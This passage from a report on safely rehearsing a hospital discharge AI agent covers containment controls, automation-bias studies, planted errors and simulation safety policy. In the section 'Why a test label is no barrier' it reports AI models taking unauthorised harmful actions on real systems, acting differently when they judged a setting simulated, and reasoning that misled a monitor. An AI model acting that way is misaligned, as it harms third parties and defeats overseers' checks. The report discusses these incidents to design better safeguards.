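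The hospital also has to control every route by which the agent's actions could have effects outside the test, even when the agent is working in a copy of the EHR. If the copy contains real patients' data, including their phone numbers, an agent that sends discharge instructions could text those patients.

For the discharge agent, the hospital might use these controls:

| Route | Control | Check before each session |
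|---|---|---|
| Patient records | A separate account that opens only the rehearsal's test patients | Try to open an invented record that is not on the list |
| Prescriptions | A stand-in pharmacy that the organisers run | Warn the real pharmacy, then send a harmless test order and see where it arrives |
| Texts and emails | A gateway that delivers only to approved numbers and addresses | Text a phone that the organisers own but have not approved |
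| Bookings | A test calendar with no real appointments | Try to book in a second test calendar that should be closed to the agent |
| Billing, public health reports and research data | Filters that remove marked records | Follow one test order through each system |
| Internet | A firewall that allows only the addresses the agent needs | Try to open an outside page that the organisers control |

Each check is harmless even if the control fails, because the message goes to the organisers' own phone or the booking takes up an invented slot. The organisers should run the checks from the agent's account, since an engineer's account may have different permissions. If any check fails, they should postpone the session.

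The agent's account should have the same permissions for test patients that it will later have for real ones. If the hospital gives it fewer, testers cannot discover that an agent meant only to book visits can also cancel them. A stand-in pharmacy or calendar should respond as the real one does, with the same delays and rejections. Blocking an action or returning a false confirmation would distort the agent's next steps, as it does in a silent trial.

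Marked records help people and software recognise a test. Iowa starts its fictional patients' surnames with "ZZZZ" because an earlier naming scheme led to confusion with real patients. Rogers and colleagues note that some staff might still take such a name for a real patient whose identity the hospital is protecting, so the hospital should tell the pharmacy, laboratory and billing office which names to expect. A separate hidden marker would be more reliable for the filters because it would still work if someone changed the name.

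The logs should record everything the agent read and sent, when it did so, and what each receiving system did. The agent's own report is not enough, because one planned failure is an agent that reports a booking as made when the clinic's system rejected it. After the session, the organisers can use the logs to cancel every remaining order and search the live systems for stray test records.

### Why a test label is no barrier

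In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases where its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests built by an outside company. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

The models responded differently to signs that the systems were real. One recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. Another eventually worked out that it was on the real internet and stopped, although it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran parts of the test. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic edited the record of the test to make this clearer, the model still took harmful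 actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three of the cases. At the time, the company thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It now thinks it relied too much on what the models said they believed. Such explanations could also mislead software. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. Anyone reviewing a hospital agent's logs should likewise give more weight to its actions than to its explanations.

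Finding a leak afterwards is also harder than preventing it. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts but missed a group that included the fourth incident, which happened in January but was not discovered until August. A hospital that relied on its logs to find leaks could learn of a stray prescription long after someone had dispensed it.

These conditions were extreme, because the models had instructions to break into a target and ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But a hospital agent could do harm in a badly isolated test without misbehaving. If the organisers tell the discharge agent that it is in a rehearsal and ask it to book a follow-up visit, it may book one, and if the calendar is real, a real patient loses the slot. The nurse in the alteplase case knew that the patient was invented,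 but the order still reached the other hospital's pharmacy.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. Internet access also needs limits when testers grant it deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had been given such access and took unauthorised actions online.

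### When the agent recognises a test

An agent may behave differently if it detects that a patient is invented, which would make the rehearsal a poor guide to real care. It might take more care because it infers that someone will grade it, or less because it infers that its actions have no consequences. The Anthropic tests offer some evidence that agents take less care. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated.

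The statement may not have caused the behaviour. The setting really was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. It also says that building tests that predict a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem. Attack exercises are also weak evidence about how an agent would handle a discharge.

A surname that begins with "ZZZZ" warns the staff but also reveals the test to the agent. The organisers could show the agent an ordinary name and display the warning only on staff screens, but in the live system, a single screen or printed label without the warning could lead someone to treat the patient as real. It is safer to keep obvious names in the live system and study their effect on the agent in the copy.

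Suppose the organisers run the same invented discharge 400 times in the copy, half with a "ZZZZ" surname and half with an ordinary one. The agent points out the conflict between the old dose and the new kidney result in 190 of the 200 runs with the obviously fake name, but in only 160 of the others. A live rehearsal with obviously fake names would then overstate how often the agent points out the conflict, giving a rate of 95% instead of 80%. If the two rates were close, the name would probably matter little, although the agent might still recognise a test from other clues, such as an empty medical history or a week of results filed in the same minute.

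## Running the rehearsal with staff and planted errors

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an account of an in situ rehearsal with an AI agent that takes actions, although hospitals may have run some without reporting them. Simulation before launch is rare even for AI that only advises. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review of 20 studies, found one that tested its tool in simulation before launch, using written cases with 14 physicians in Japan.

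A few earlier studies come closer to this kind of rehearsal. The University of Melbourne's *Evaluation of AI-enabled transcription for hospital use through simulation testing* describes tests of a transcription tool with staff of a regional health service before the service adopted it. In *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* (Monzani, Barra and colleagues, 2026), 12 specialists in Italy each used a chatbot while leading a simulated emergency involving a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. They found the chatbot novel but inefficient and hard to depend on, and said its long answers gave them more to check when they had the least time.

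Neither tool could place an order or book a visit. For evidence on how staff respond to an agent's errors, a hospital has to rely on experiments in which researchers gave clinicians wrong advice and recorded what they did.

### The Imperial College intensive care study

The most useful of these experiments is reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). It put 38 intensive care physicians, one at a time, in a simulation suite at Imperial College London with a manikin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a screen showing an AI system's advice. A researcher played the bedside nurse and gave only standard answers. Every patient had sepsis, and the physician had to set the next hour's doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure.

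Each physician examined six patients and, for each one, chose the doses, saw the AI's recommendation and chose again. The researchers then asked whether the physician would stop the recommendation if it were about to take effect automatically. That question makes the study unusually relevant to agents, although it was hypothetical. The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves. Four were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. The first was always safe, so that physicians could get used to the room and develop some trust in the system.

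Of the 228 trials, 76 had unsafe advice. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% rejection rate for unsafe advice in the study's abstract includes cases in which physicians let the advice stand and asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues reasonably expect that a senior doctor would usually have rejected it. However, nobody played the senior doctor, and physicians had already asked for help in 40% of trials before they saw any advice. In a live rehearsal, a real senior doctor could take the call, possibly while busy with something else, and might approve the error.

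Junior physicians asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). If a ward relies on junior physicians to approve an agent's drafts, and they normally have someone to ask, they should have someone to ask during the rehearsal too.

The 29% also matters. Physicians stopped about 63 unsafe recommendations and 44 safe ones, so roughly two in five stops blocked safe treatment. Some of this was ordinary disagreement, since physicians with identical information chose widely different doses. But stopping a correct order on a ward takes time and can delay care, so organisers should count stops of safe recommendations as well as unsafe ones.

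Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the physicians. When the AI's advice was unsafe, these physicians fixed their gaze on its screen 37% more often, but they did not look more at its explanations or significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient. They apparently noticed that the advice was odd but did not go back to the patient's data to find out why. Reviewers could therefore miss the discharge agent's outdated dose, because it looks normal on the approval screen and only the chart shows the conflict.

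Each physician had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in and accepted unsafe advice they had first decided to stop.

Festor and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme doses may have inflated the catch rate. The physicians were under no time pressure and made a single decision for each patient. Intensive care doctors also usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose. The suite had real monitors and alarms but couldn't reproduce the competing demands of a working unit.

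### Experiments in which doctors did worse

Doctors caught far fewer errors in drafted messages to patients. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 AI drafts, four of which contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the four errors were a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognize signs of a possible blood clot, and the misidentification of a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four.

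Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A logged edit is therefore not enough to show that the physician caught the error. After the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

In ordinary work, clinicians can ignore such drafts and write their own replies. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of 75 professionals at a New York health system, clinicians used only 19.4% of the drafts. Ignoring the discharge agent would take more effort, because the doctor would have to write roughly 10 orders for each patient.

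Radiologists also followed wrong suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists never rated mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from wrong suggestions lowering accuracy and how much from correct ones raising it.

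An AI's omissions can be as harmful as its wrong advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these cases less when the AI had flagged nothing. The Imperial physicians, by contrast, looked harder at unsafe advice. A missing referral leaves nothing on the approval screen for a doctor to notice, whereas a strange dose may attract attention.

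Training does not reliably prevent the problem. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. All could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, but the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations on three cases for half the physicians. That half averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others averaged 84.9%. These averages appear to cover all six cases, so the effect on the three faulty ones was probably larger. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

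A warning does not reliably prevent it either. In *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, Lyell, Lustig and colleagues told 34 medical students that the AI advice on chest X-rays had sometimes been wrong and that they should always check it. The students diagnosed 60% of cases correctly without advice, 81% with correct advice and 49% with incorrect advice.

| Experiment | Participants | Cases with planted errors | Main result |
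|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | 38 intensive care physicians | 2 of 6 | Stopped 83% of unsafe advice |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | 4 of 18 | Corrected about a third of faulty drafts |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40, after 10 correct suggestions | 20% to 46% correct when the suggestion was wrong, depending on experience |
| Trial in Pakistan | 44 AI-trained physicians | 3 of 6 for half the group | Scored 73% with planted errors, 85% without |
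| Lyell and colleagues | 34 medical students | 3 of 9, with no advice in another 3 | 49% correct with wrong advice, 60% with none |

### Why catch rates differ

The experiments define success differently. The Imperial physicians succeeded if they stopped an unsafe dose, whatever dose they then chose, whereas the radiologists had to reject a wrong suggestion and also find the correct rating. People also make some of the same mistakes without AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 physicians conducted 260 simulated consultations. A real AI assistant ran in all of them, but physicians could see its suggestions in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% if they could not.

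The 17-percentage-point difference was not statistically significant and is much smaller than the 55.8% that a simple count of agreement with the AI would give. A hospital can make the same comparison by asking a few doctors to write the discharge orders without the agent.

The size of the error probably explains much of the rest. A physician can recognise an extreme dose from general knowledge, but has to know that morning's kidney result to recognise an outdated one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify.

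The Imperial physicians also chose their own doses before they saw the AI's advice, which gave them something to compare it with, and the researchers asked them every time whether they would stop it. The physicians in Biro's study started from a finished draft, as the covering doctor on the invented ward does. The Imperial figure of 83% is therefore probably too optimistic for the discharge agent.

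Expectation and workload are harder to assess. The message study raised the possibility that a run of good drafts had made the physicians less vigilant. On a ward where only one draft in a hundred is wrong, doctors would see far longer runs of good drafts. Errors were much more frequent in all these experiments than they should be in practice, which would tend to make participants more suspicious and raise the catch rate. But the radiologists did badly even though 30% of their last 40 suggestions were wrong, perhaps because people who don't recognise an error don't learn that errors are common.

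Most of the experiments also gave participants little else to do. Cusacovich and colleagues told physicians to work from home in a quiet room with a headset. No experiment varied all these conditions separately, so their relative importance is uncertain. A hospital can't apply a catch rate from another setting to its own ward.

### Briefing and roles

The briefing should tell staff what the agent does, what it is not meant to do and what its known limits are, as *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* (Shaikh and Eppich, 2026) recommends before any scenario with an AI agent. It is best to use the material staff will receive at go-live, because a longer or more alarming briefing would test people who know more than ward staff will. The Imperial researchers described their fictional AI as validated on past data but not yet tested in live use, which gave physicians a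 reason for caution without revealing that some of the advice was unsafe.

Organisers also have to decide whether to announce the session. The New York cardiac arrest teams responded as if each call were real because they didn't know when a simulation would happen. This is harder to arrange with an agent, since staff who log in to a copy of the EHR know they are in an exercise. An unannounced test would need invented patients in the live system, and someone might act on a test order. It would also raise questions about whether staff had consented to being deceived.

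Announced sessions are the better starting point, but staff will probably catch a high share of the planted errors in them. Dratsch told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that automation bias can decrease when people feel accountable for their decisions, and a doctor being observed is likely to feel accountable. A missed error in these conditions therefore gives the hospital good reason to worry, while a caught error is weaker evidence that staff would catch it unobserved. As a compromise, the hospital could tell staff that several sessions will take place over a month and that only some will contain planted errors.

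Ward staff should play their usual roles, as they do in New Zealand's NetworkZ programme. The Imperial researchers needed a scripted nurse so that every physician had the same experience, but a real nurse or pharmacist might catch an error the doctor misses. Testing doctors alone would also not show how AI affects the team. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a small randomised trial, teams with a language model talked less and often deferred to it. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team using the model chose the wrong answer.

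A few people do need scripts. An actor can play the patient, and an organiser can phone as a relative. The ward doctor who changes the dose can know the plan but should answer any question truthfully, as they would on a normal day.

### Real agent or scripted output

A script ensures that the error occurs and that every participant sees the same one. That made it possible to compare junior and senior physicians at Imperial. But a scripted agent behaves only as its writers expect. Shaikh and Eppich argue that a simulated agent should have the delays, style, expressions of uncertainty and failures of the real one, instead of being an idealised helper.

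The real agent can reveal problems that nobody would write into a script, as the Italian chatbot did with its long answers. Its own errors can be useful too. In *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, Jalilian, Barra and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that listens while staff hand a patient over from surgery to intensive care and then writes a note. It made an average of 3.6 errors per note, none of them planted. When trainees used the tool, the errors helped them think critically about AI during the debriefing. But chance errors are hard to compare between sessions, and the one the hospital most wants to study may not occur.

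For the discharge agent, the organisers can combine the two approaches by running the real agent on one invented patient and filling the rest of the doctor's queue with saved drafts for seven others. A clinician checks the saved drafts beforehand. At five minutes each, checking 70 drafts takes almost six hours, but later sessions can reuse them.

Creating the conditions for an error is also better than editing the agent's output. If the organisers change the dose in a draft by hand, the agent's message to the patient will still show the original dose, and staff may detect the tampering instead of the fault. If the agent instead reads the medication list before the dose changes, its orders and its message will both contain the old dose, as they would in a real failure. The organisers should keep a saved version in case the agent notices the new result and corrects itself.

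### Whether to plant errors, and how many

NetworkZ avoids provoking errors, and Weller and colleagues describe its strong emphasis on psychological safety, which means people can speak up or make a mistake without fear of humiliation. Planted errors can damage that sense of safety. Someone who falls for a trick in front of colleagues may blame the organisers and avoid the next session. The hospital may also learn more about how staff respond to the trick than about how the ward works.

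These are good reasons in a programme that teaches teamwork, because managing a haemorrhage is difficult enough without deception. But having a doctor approve an agent's drafts protects the patient only when a draft is wrong. If one draft in a hundred is wrong, a session with 80 drafts may well contain no errors, and the hospital would learn nothing about whether the doctor can catch one. The case for planting errors is therefore stronger for agents than for medical emergencies.

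The organisers can still respect most of NetworkZ's reasons by planting errors only in the agent's work. The chart, the laboratory results and colleagues' answers should be true, so that anyone who checks can find the correct dose. The error should be one the agent has made in testing or could plausibly make on that ward. The organisers should tell staff in the briefing that some sessions contain errors and that the hospital is testing its safeguards, not grading individuals.

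One planted error among 80 drafts is close to the rate assumed for the invented ward. Planting ten would produce more data per session, but after the second or third the doctor would start reading every line, and the later catches would be poor evidence of how well the doctor catches errors on an ordinary day. If the hospital wants to test several kinds of error, it is better to use different sessions and different staff. A simulation centre can plant more errors when comparing approval screens, because both groups of doctors face the same artificial conditions.

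### A discharge, minute by minute

In this scenario, the invented patient is Mrs Ellis, aged 74, who takes digoxin, a heart drug cleared by the kidneys. When kidney function falls, the usual dose can become toxic. The participants are the covering doctor, the ward pharmacist, a nurse and the ward clerk. Other staff look after their real patients. The ward doctor who changes the dose helps to stage the error. One organiser runs the computers and telephone, and two others observe. The rehearsal uses a copy of the EHR on the ward's usual computers.

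| Time | What happens | What the organisers record |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent reads Mrs Ellis's record and drafts 10 orders, including digoxin 250 micrograms a day | Which medication list the agent read |
| 10:30 | The organisers file a blood result that shows reduced kidney function | Whether the agent reads the result |
| 10:35 | The ward doctor halves the digoxin to 125 micrograms and notes the reason | The time of the change |
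| 11:30 | The organisers check the draft; if the agent has corrected it, they switch to the saved version | Whether the agent corrected itself |
| 11:40 | Mrs Ellis's instructions, with the old dose, reach a phone that the organisers own | The exact wording |
| 11:50 | Staff hear the briefing and log in to the copy | Any questions about the agent |
| 12:00 | The covering doctor opens 80 drafts, with Mrs Ellis fifth of eight patients | Time spent on each draft |
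| 12:06 | An organiser telephones the doctor with a routine result for another invented patient | How long the interruption lasts |
| 12:12 | The doctor reaches Mrs Ellis's drafts at about this time | Whether the doctor opens the chart or the kidney result |
| 12:15 | The approved prescription reaches the pharmacist | What the pharmacist checks and whom the pharmacist calls |
| 12:18 | An organiser brings an empty medicine box labelled with the dose that the pharmacist released | The dose on the label |
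| 12:20 | The nurse goes through the medicines with the actor playing Mrs Ellis, who shows the message if the nurse asks about her instructions | Whether the nurse compares the box, the message and the chart |
| 12:23 | Mrs Ellis's "daughter" telephones the clerk, reads out the dose in the message and asks whether it is right | Who takes the question and where they look for the answer |
| 12:25 | The organisers stop the scenario | What dose Mrs Ellis would take at home |

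The doctor has just under 19 seconds for each draft, which is within the 10 to 30 seconds assumed earlier for the invented ward, so the queue puts some pressure on the doctor but is possible to finish. If the covering doctor normally has other work at noon, the organisers can add more telephone calls, but they should not make the session harder than the ward's busiest ordinary day.

The later checks depend on what happens at 12:12. If the doctor corrects the dose, the box is labelled 125 micrograms but the message still gives 250, so the nurse or the patient can notice the mismatch. If the doctor and pharmacist both miss the error, the box and the message show the same wrong dose, which looks more trustworthy to the nurse than if the error had been half corrected.

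The organisers should decide before the session what counts as a catch. In this case, a full catch requires the right dose in the box and a corrected message to Mrs Ellis before her daughter calls at 12:23. Correcting only the prescription is a partial catch. The organisers should count anything staff correct after the call separately, because a real patient may not have a daughter who rings the ward.

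Correcting the message may be the hardest part, since someone must know that the agent sent it and how to send a correction. Published agents rarely help much with this. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a review of 49 studies, found that only about 4% of the systems had full error recovery, such as the ability to undo an action.

### Observing and debriefing

The person running the scenario should not also be its main observer. *Generative AI in simulation debriefings* notes that even experienced facilitators can miss subtle but important moments because they have so much to manage. With two observers, one can stay with the doctor while the other follows the prescription to the pharmacist and nurse. Screen recordings and the EHR's access log can show whether the doctor opened the kidney result, and they are more practical on a ward than eye-tracking. At Imperial, physicians wearing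 eye-tracking glasses had to carry a laptop in a backpack, and the glasses yielded data for only half of them.

The organisers should interfere as little as possible once the scenario begins. *DischargeBench* (2026) is a software test of AI that explains discharge instructions to simulated patients. Its supervising program can correct the simulated patient if its replies become unrealistic, but it only records what the AI educator does. Likewise, an organiser can quietly correct an actor who forgets a symptom but should leave the agent alone, unless one of its actions could affect someone outside the exercise.

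The 20 minutes after the scenario are for debriefing. Before revealing the planted error, it helps to ask participants whether any draft worried them, because after the reveal it is harder for them to remember accurately what they had noticed. A doctor who never saw the conflict may need a better screen, while one who saw it but assumed the pharmacist would deal with it may need a clearer division of responsibility.

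The organisers should then explain exactly what they planted and which parts of the agent's behaviour were real. The Imperial researchers told every physician that the AI's advice was invented, so that the experience would not bias their view of later systems. Monzani and colleagues asked each specialist a standard set of questions about workload, trust, the effect on the team's work and particular exchanges with the chatbot. Shaikh and Eppich recommend structured questions about how people responded when the AI was wrong.

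In Mrs Ellis's case, useful questions include what the doctor looked at before approving the digoxin, what would have made the new kidney result hard to miss, and whom the nurse would have called about the message. "Why didn't you check?" is less useful because people tend to answer it with an apology. The organisers should also ask about the correct drafts that staff stopped or rewrote. If the doctor spent six minutes correcting a harmless referral and then rushed the digoxin approval, the time spent on the referral helps explain the mistake.

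## Protecting real patients during a rehearsal

The best-documented harm from simulation materials happened in clinics that weren't running simulations. In 2014, outpatient clinics in the United States infused patients with non-sterile salt water that a company called Wallcur had made for practising on manikins. *Adverse Events Associated with Administration of Simulation Intravenous Fluids to Patients*, the official Centers for Disease Control and Prevention account by Robyn, Hunter and colleagues, traced the bags to 43 clinics in 23 states. None of the clinics knew they were buying training bags. Ten clinics may have given the fluid to 45 patients. By February 2015, investigators knew of 25 people with adverse events, 11 of whom had needed hospital care. Two patients who received the fluid died, but nobody could tell whether it had caused their deaths.

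The clinics bought the simulation bags from their normal suppliers during national saline shortages. At two New York clinics, the ordering system showed that the usual saline was unavailable and directed staff to choose an alternative. The bags closely resembled real ones, and the words identifying them as simulation products were less than 2 mm high.

Wallcur recalled the bags and, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), added warning stickers to the packaging. The FDA later tested 11 bags and found large amounts of endotoxin, a bacterial poison that causes fever (Brennan, 2016, *FDA Questions How Company's 'Training Products' Entered US Drug Supply Chain*). In January 2016, the agency wrote to two distributors that had sold the product as saline for treating patients.

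This episode shows how a training product can reach patients when each person in a supply chain trusts the one before, but not how often in situ simulation hurts anyone. Electronic orders can also go to the wrong place, like the test prescriptions that Surescripts found had reached real pharmacies.

### Accidents and near misses

Evidence of harm from simulations in working hospitals is mostly anecdotal. *Simulation safety first* (Raemer, Hannenberg and Mullen, 2018) describes a participant who telephoned the hospital operator during a simulation, reported a cardiac arrest and invented a room number in another building. Staff needed hours to sort out the confusion. Conversely, when an obstetrician who ran a simulation centre called a colleague to help with two real emergencies, the colleague came reluctantly, thinking it was an exercise.

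Gold Coast Health, an Australian health service with two main hospitals, has had similar near misses. *Developing a simulation safety policy for translational simulation programs in healthcare* (Brazil, Scott and colleagues, 2022) reports that most happened when clinicians became so absorbed in a scenario that they set off the real emergency call system. In another case, security officers forcefully restrained an actor because they didn't know that the behavioural emergency was staged.

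*Health and safety considerations for healthcare simulation* (O'Dea, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for articles on the physical risks of simulation, which found only 16 from 2010 to mid-2025. Half were commentaries, guidance or editorials. Seven articles (44%) covered contamination of the care area with simulation-only drugs, equipment or supplies, and six (38%) covered interference with real care. These percentages reflect what people in the field worry about and don't measure how often these problems occur.

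### Whether anyone has looked for harm

Researchers have rarely checked how a simulation affects the patients nearby. In *Is in situ simulation in emergency medicine safe?*, Truchot, Boucher and colleagues (2022) reviewed 81 studies and found that 33 assessed safety in some way. Of these, 24 looked for latent safety threats, which concern future patients. Nine gave cancellation rates, and three covered accidents and reported none. None of the studies measured whether real patients waited longer or left without being seen. The absence of reported harm is therefore weak evidence that simulations are safe.

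*IN SITU* (Truchot, Raymond-Dufresne and colleagues, 2026), a later study at a Quebec trauma centre, did measure these effects, comparing the six hours before each of 18 simulations with the six hours after. After announced sessions, waits rose from 1.6 to 2.7 hours in the area for patients who could walk. An average of 8.4 patients left without being seen after unannounced sessions, compared with about 4.4 after announced ones.

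The time of day may explain much of both results. All but one of the announced sessions began between 6:45 and 8 a.m., so the six hours before them were mostly at night. An average of 18 new patients arrived in those hours and 58 in the six hours afterwards, which would lengthen waits with or without a simulation. The unannounced sessions took place later in the day, when the department was busier. An average of 3.8 patients left without being seen in the six hours before these sessions, compared with 0.8 before the announced ones. Most of the difference between the two formats therefore existed before the simulations started.

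The researchers conclude that the sessions had no impact on patient safety, but their data can't establish that because only five sessions were unannounced, the study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and there were no comparison days without a simulation. A hospital that rehearses its discharge agent at noon should compare the number of delayed discharges, late medicines and unanswered call bells during the rehearsal with the number at noon on ordinary weekdays.

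### Strong and weak precautions

O'Dea and colleagues classified the precautions in their 16 articles using the hierarchy of controls, a ranking from workplace safety. Elimination, which removes the hazard, is the strongest. Substitution, which replaces the hazard with something less dangerous, ranks second, followed by engineering controls, such as guards and barriers. Administrative controls, including rules, training, labels and checklists, rank lower because they work only if people follow them. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves, ranks last.

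Fifteen of the 16 articles (94%) recommended administrative controls, and three (19%) recommended engineering controls. The share recommending elimination is 37% in the review's text but 50% in its table. None recommended substitution. Precautions for patients were stronger than those for staff and learners because more of them removed the hazard. For example, a team that uses only real, in-date drugs cannot leave fake ones behind.

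For a test prescription, elimination would mean rehearsing in a copy of the EHR with no connection to any real pharmacy. Using a stand-in pharmacy is substitution, and a gateway that blocks unapproved addresses is an engineering control. Phoning the real pharmacist with a warning is an administrative control, and it fails if the pharmacist goes to lunch before the order arrives. The hospital should still make the call, but it shouldn't rely on the call alone.

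### A safety policy and someone to apply it

Two simulation educators at Gold Coast Health led the writing of its safety policy. The work took 18 months and involved pharmacists, engineers, porters and the hospital switchboard. Every in situ simulation now has a simulation safety officer. The organisers hold a safety briefing among themselves and repeat it when they introduce the participants. Signs and uniforms identify the simulation team.

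The policy draws on a pledge of ten practices from the Foundation for Healthcare Simulation Safety, which Raemer and colleagues founded. Brazil and colleagues call the practices Raemer's "ten commandments". According to University of Pécs Medical School's *The Simulation Safety Pledge*, a programme that takes the pledge promises to label all its equipment, supplies and drugs as not for human use, to keep teaching its staff about the hazards, and to tell participants about them every time. In their editorial, Raemer and colleagues also recommend controlling access to simulation supplies, counting items before and after each session, and running a failure mode analysis on the simulation itself. The Society for Simulation in Healthcare has since taken over the foundation's work, according to the society's *Healthcare Simulation Safety*.

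These practices are sensible, but Truchot and colleagues noted in a 2022 review that they rest on logic rather than evidence. The three promises above are also administrative controls, so they depend on people remembering them.

The safety briefing has to cover people outside the exercise too. *In Situ Simulation Safety Checklist* (Brazil and Purdy, 2018) recommends telling other staff in the area that a simulation is under way and who the safety lead is, and explicitly encouraging staff, patients and families to raise concerns with that person. Participants need to know which actions are real. For the discharge agent, the organisers might tell them, "You may phone the ward pharmacist, who is taking part. Please don't phone the main pharmacy, the bed office or any number in the patient's record."

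In the rehearsal with Mrs Ellis, the invented patient on digoxin, the safety officer should not be one of the two observers, because an observer following a prescription to the pharmacist can't watch the rest of the ward. The actor playing Mrs Ellis needs a visible badge and a way to stop the scene, since a nurse who missed the briefing might give the actor a real drug.

### No-go rules and cancellations

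No-go rules are conditions set in advance, such as short staffing, under which organisers will not run a simulation. *"No-Go Considerations" for In Situ Simulation Safety* (Bajaj, Minors and colleagues, 2018) sets out when teams should cancel, postpone or move one. O'Dea and colleagues consider such rules particularly robust because they don't rely on one person's last-minute judgement. Without them, a nurse in charge might have to argue with organisers who have spent days preparing. *Enhancing safety of a system-wide in situ simulation program using no-go considerations* (Minors, Yusaf and Bentley, 2023) examines the use of these rules in simulations of cardiac arrest in pregnancy.

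For the discharge agent on the invented 28-bed ward, the rules might be:

| Area | Cancel or stop if |
|---|---|
| Staffing | The ward is short of a nurse, or nobody is free to approve the real discharges |
| Patients | A patient needs urgent review or is waiting for an emergency team |
| Space | Staff caring for real patients are waiting for a computer |
| Software | The live EHR is failing, or someone has changed the agent or its connections since the last check |
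| Containment | Any of the checks on the agent's access has failed |
| Organisers | The safety officer, or the engineer who can cut off the agent, is absent |

The organisers can check these conditions the afternoon before and again at 11:45, just before the briefing. The safety officer watches for them throughout the rehearsal. The nurse in charge should be able to cancel at any point without giving a reason.

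Cancellations are common. *Inhospital cardiac arrest*, a study of simulated arrests on hospital wards, reports that 36 simulations went ahead and 30 were cancelled. Of the cancellations, 12 were due to acute patients, 8 to the pandemic, 7 to lack of capacity and 3 to other reasons. Six of the 36 simulations were interrupted. Excluding the pandemic cancellations, 30 of 58 planned simulations ran to the end. At that rate, a hospital would have to schedule about 19 rehearsals to complete 10.

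Predicting cancellations earlier would save staff time. Croft, Gerhart and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether a standard crowding score could do this for emergency departments, in *National Emergency Department Overcrowding Scale as a Predictor*. A medical ward would need its own measure, such as the number of patients whose condition is worsening.

The discharge rehearsal conflicts with these rules because it is most informative at noon, when real patients most need the covering doctor. One solution is to bring the participants in outside their shifts, as the Quebec team did for its announced sessions, so that the ward keeps its full staff. The briefing, scenario and debriefing take about an hour, and paying a doctor, a pharmacist, a nurse and a clerk for that hour is a modest expense for not disrupting real discharges.

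Staff in Quebec preferred this format. Some told the researchers that unannounced sessions forced colleagues to cover for those called away. The hospital cancelled four of its nine planned unannounced sessions, two because of nursing shortages and two because exhausted nurses refused to take part. Organisers who ignore such complaints may lose the staff they need for later rehearsals.

### How an agent could harm someone outside the exercise

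The following harms are inferences from accidents involving people, test patients and simulation supplies. Nobody appears to have published a case of a hospital agent causing them during a live rehearsal.

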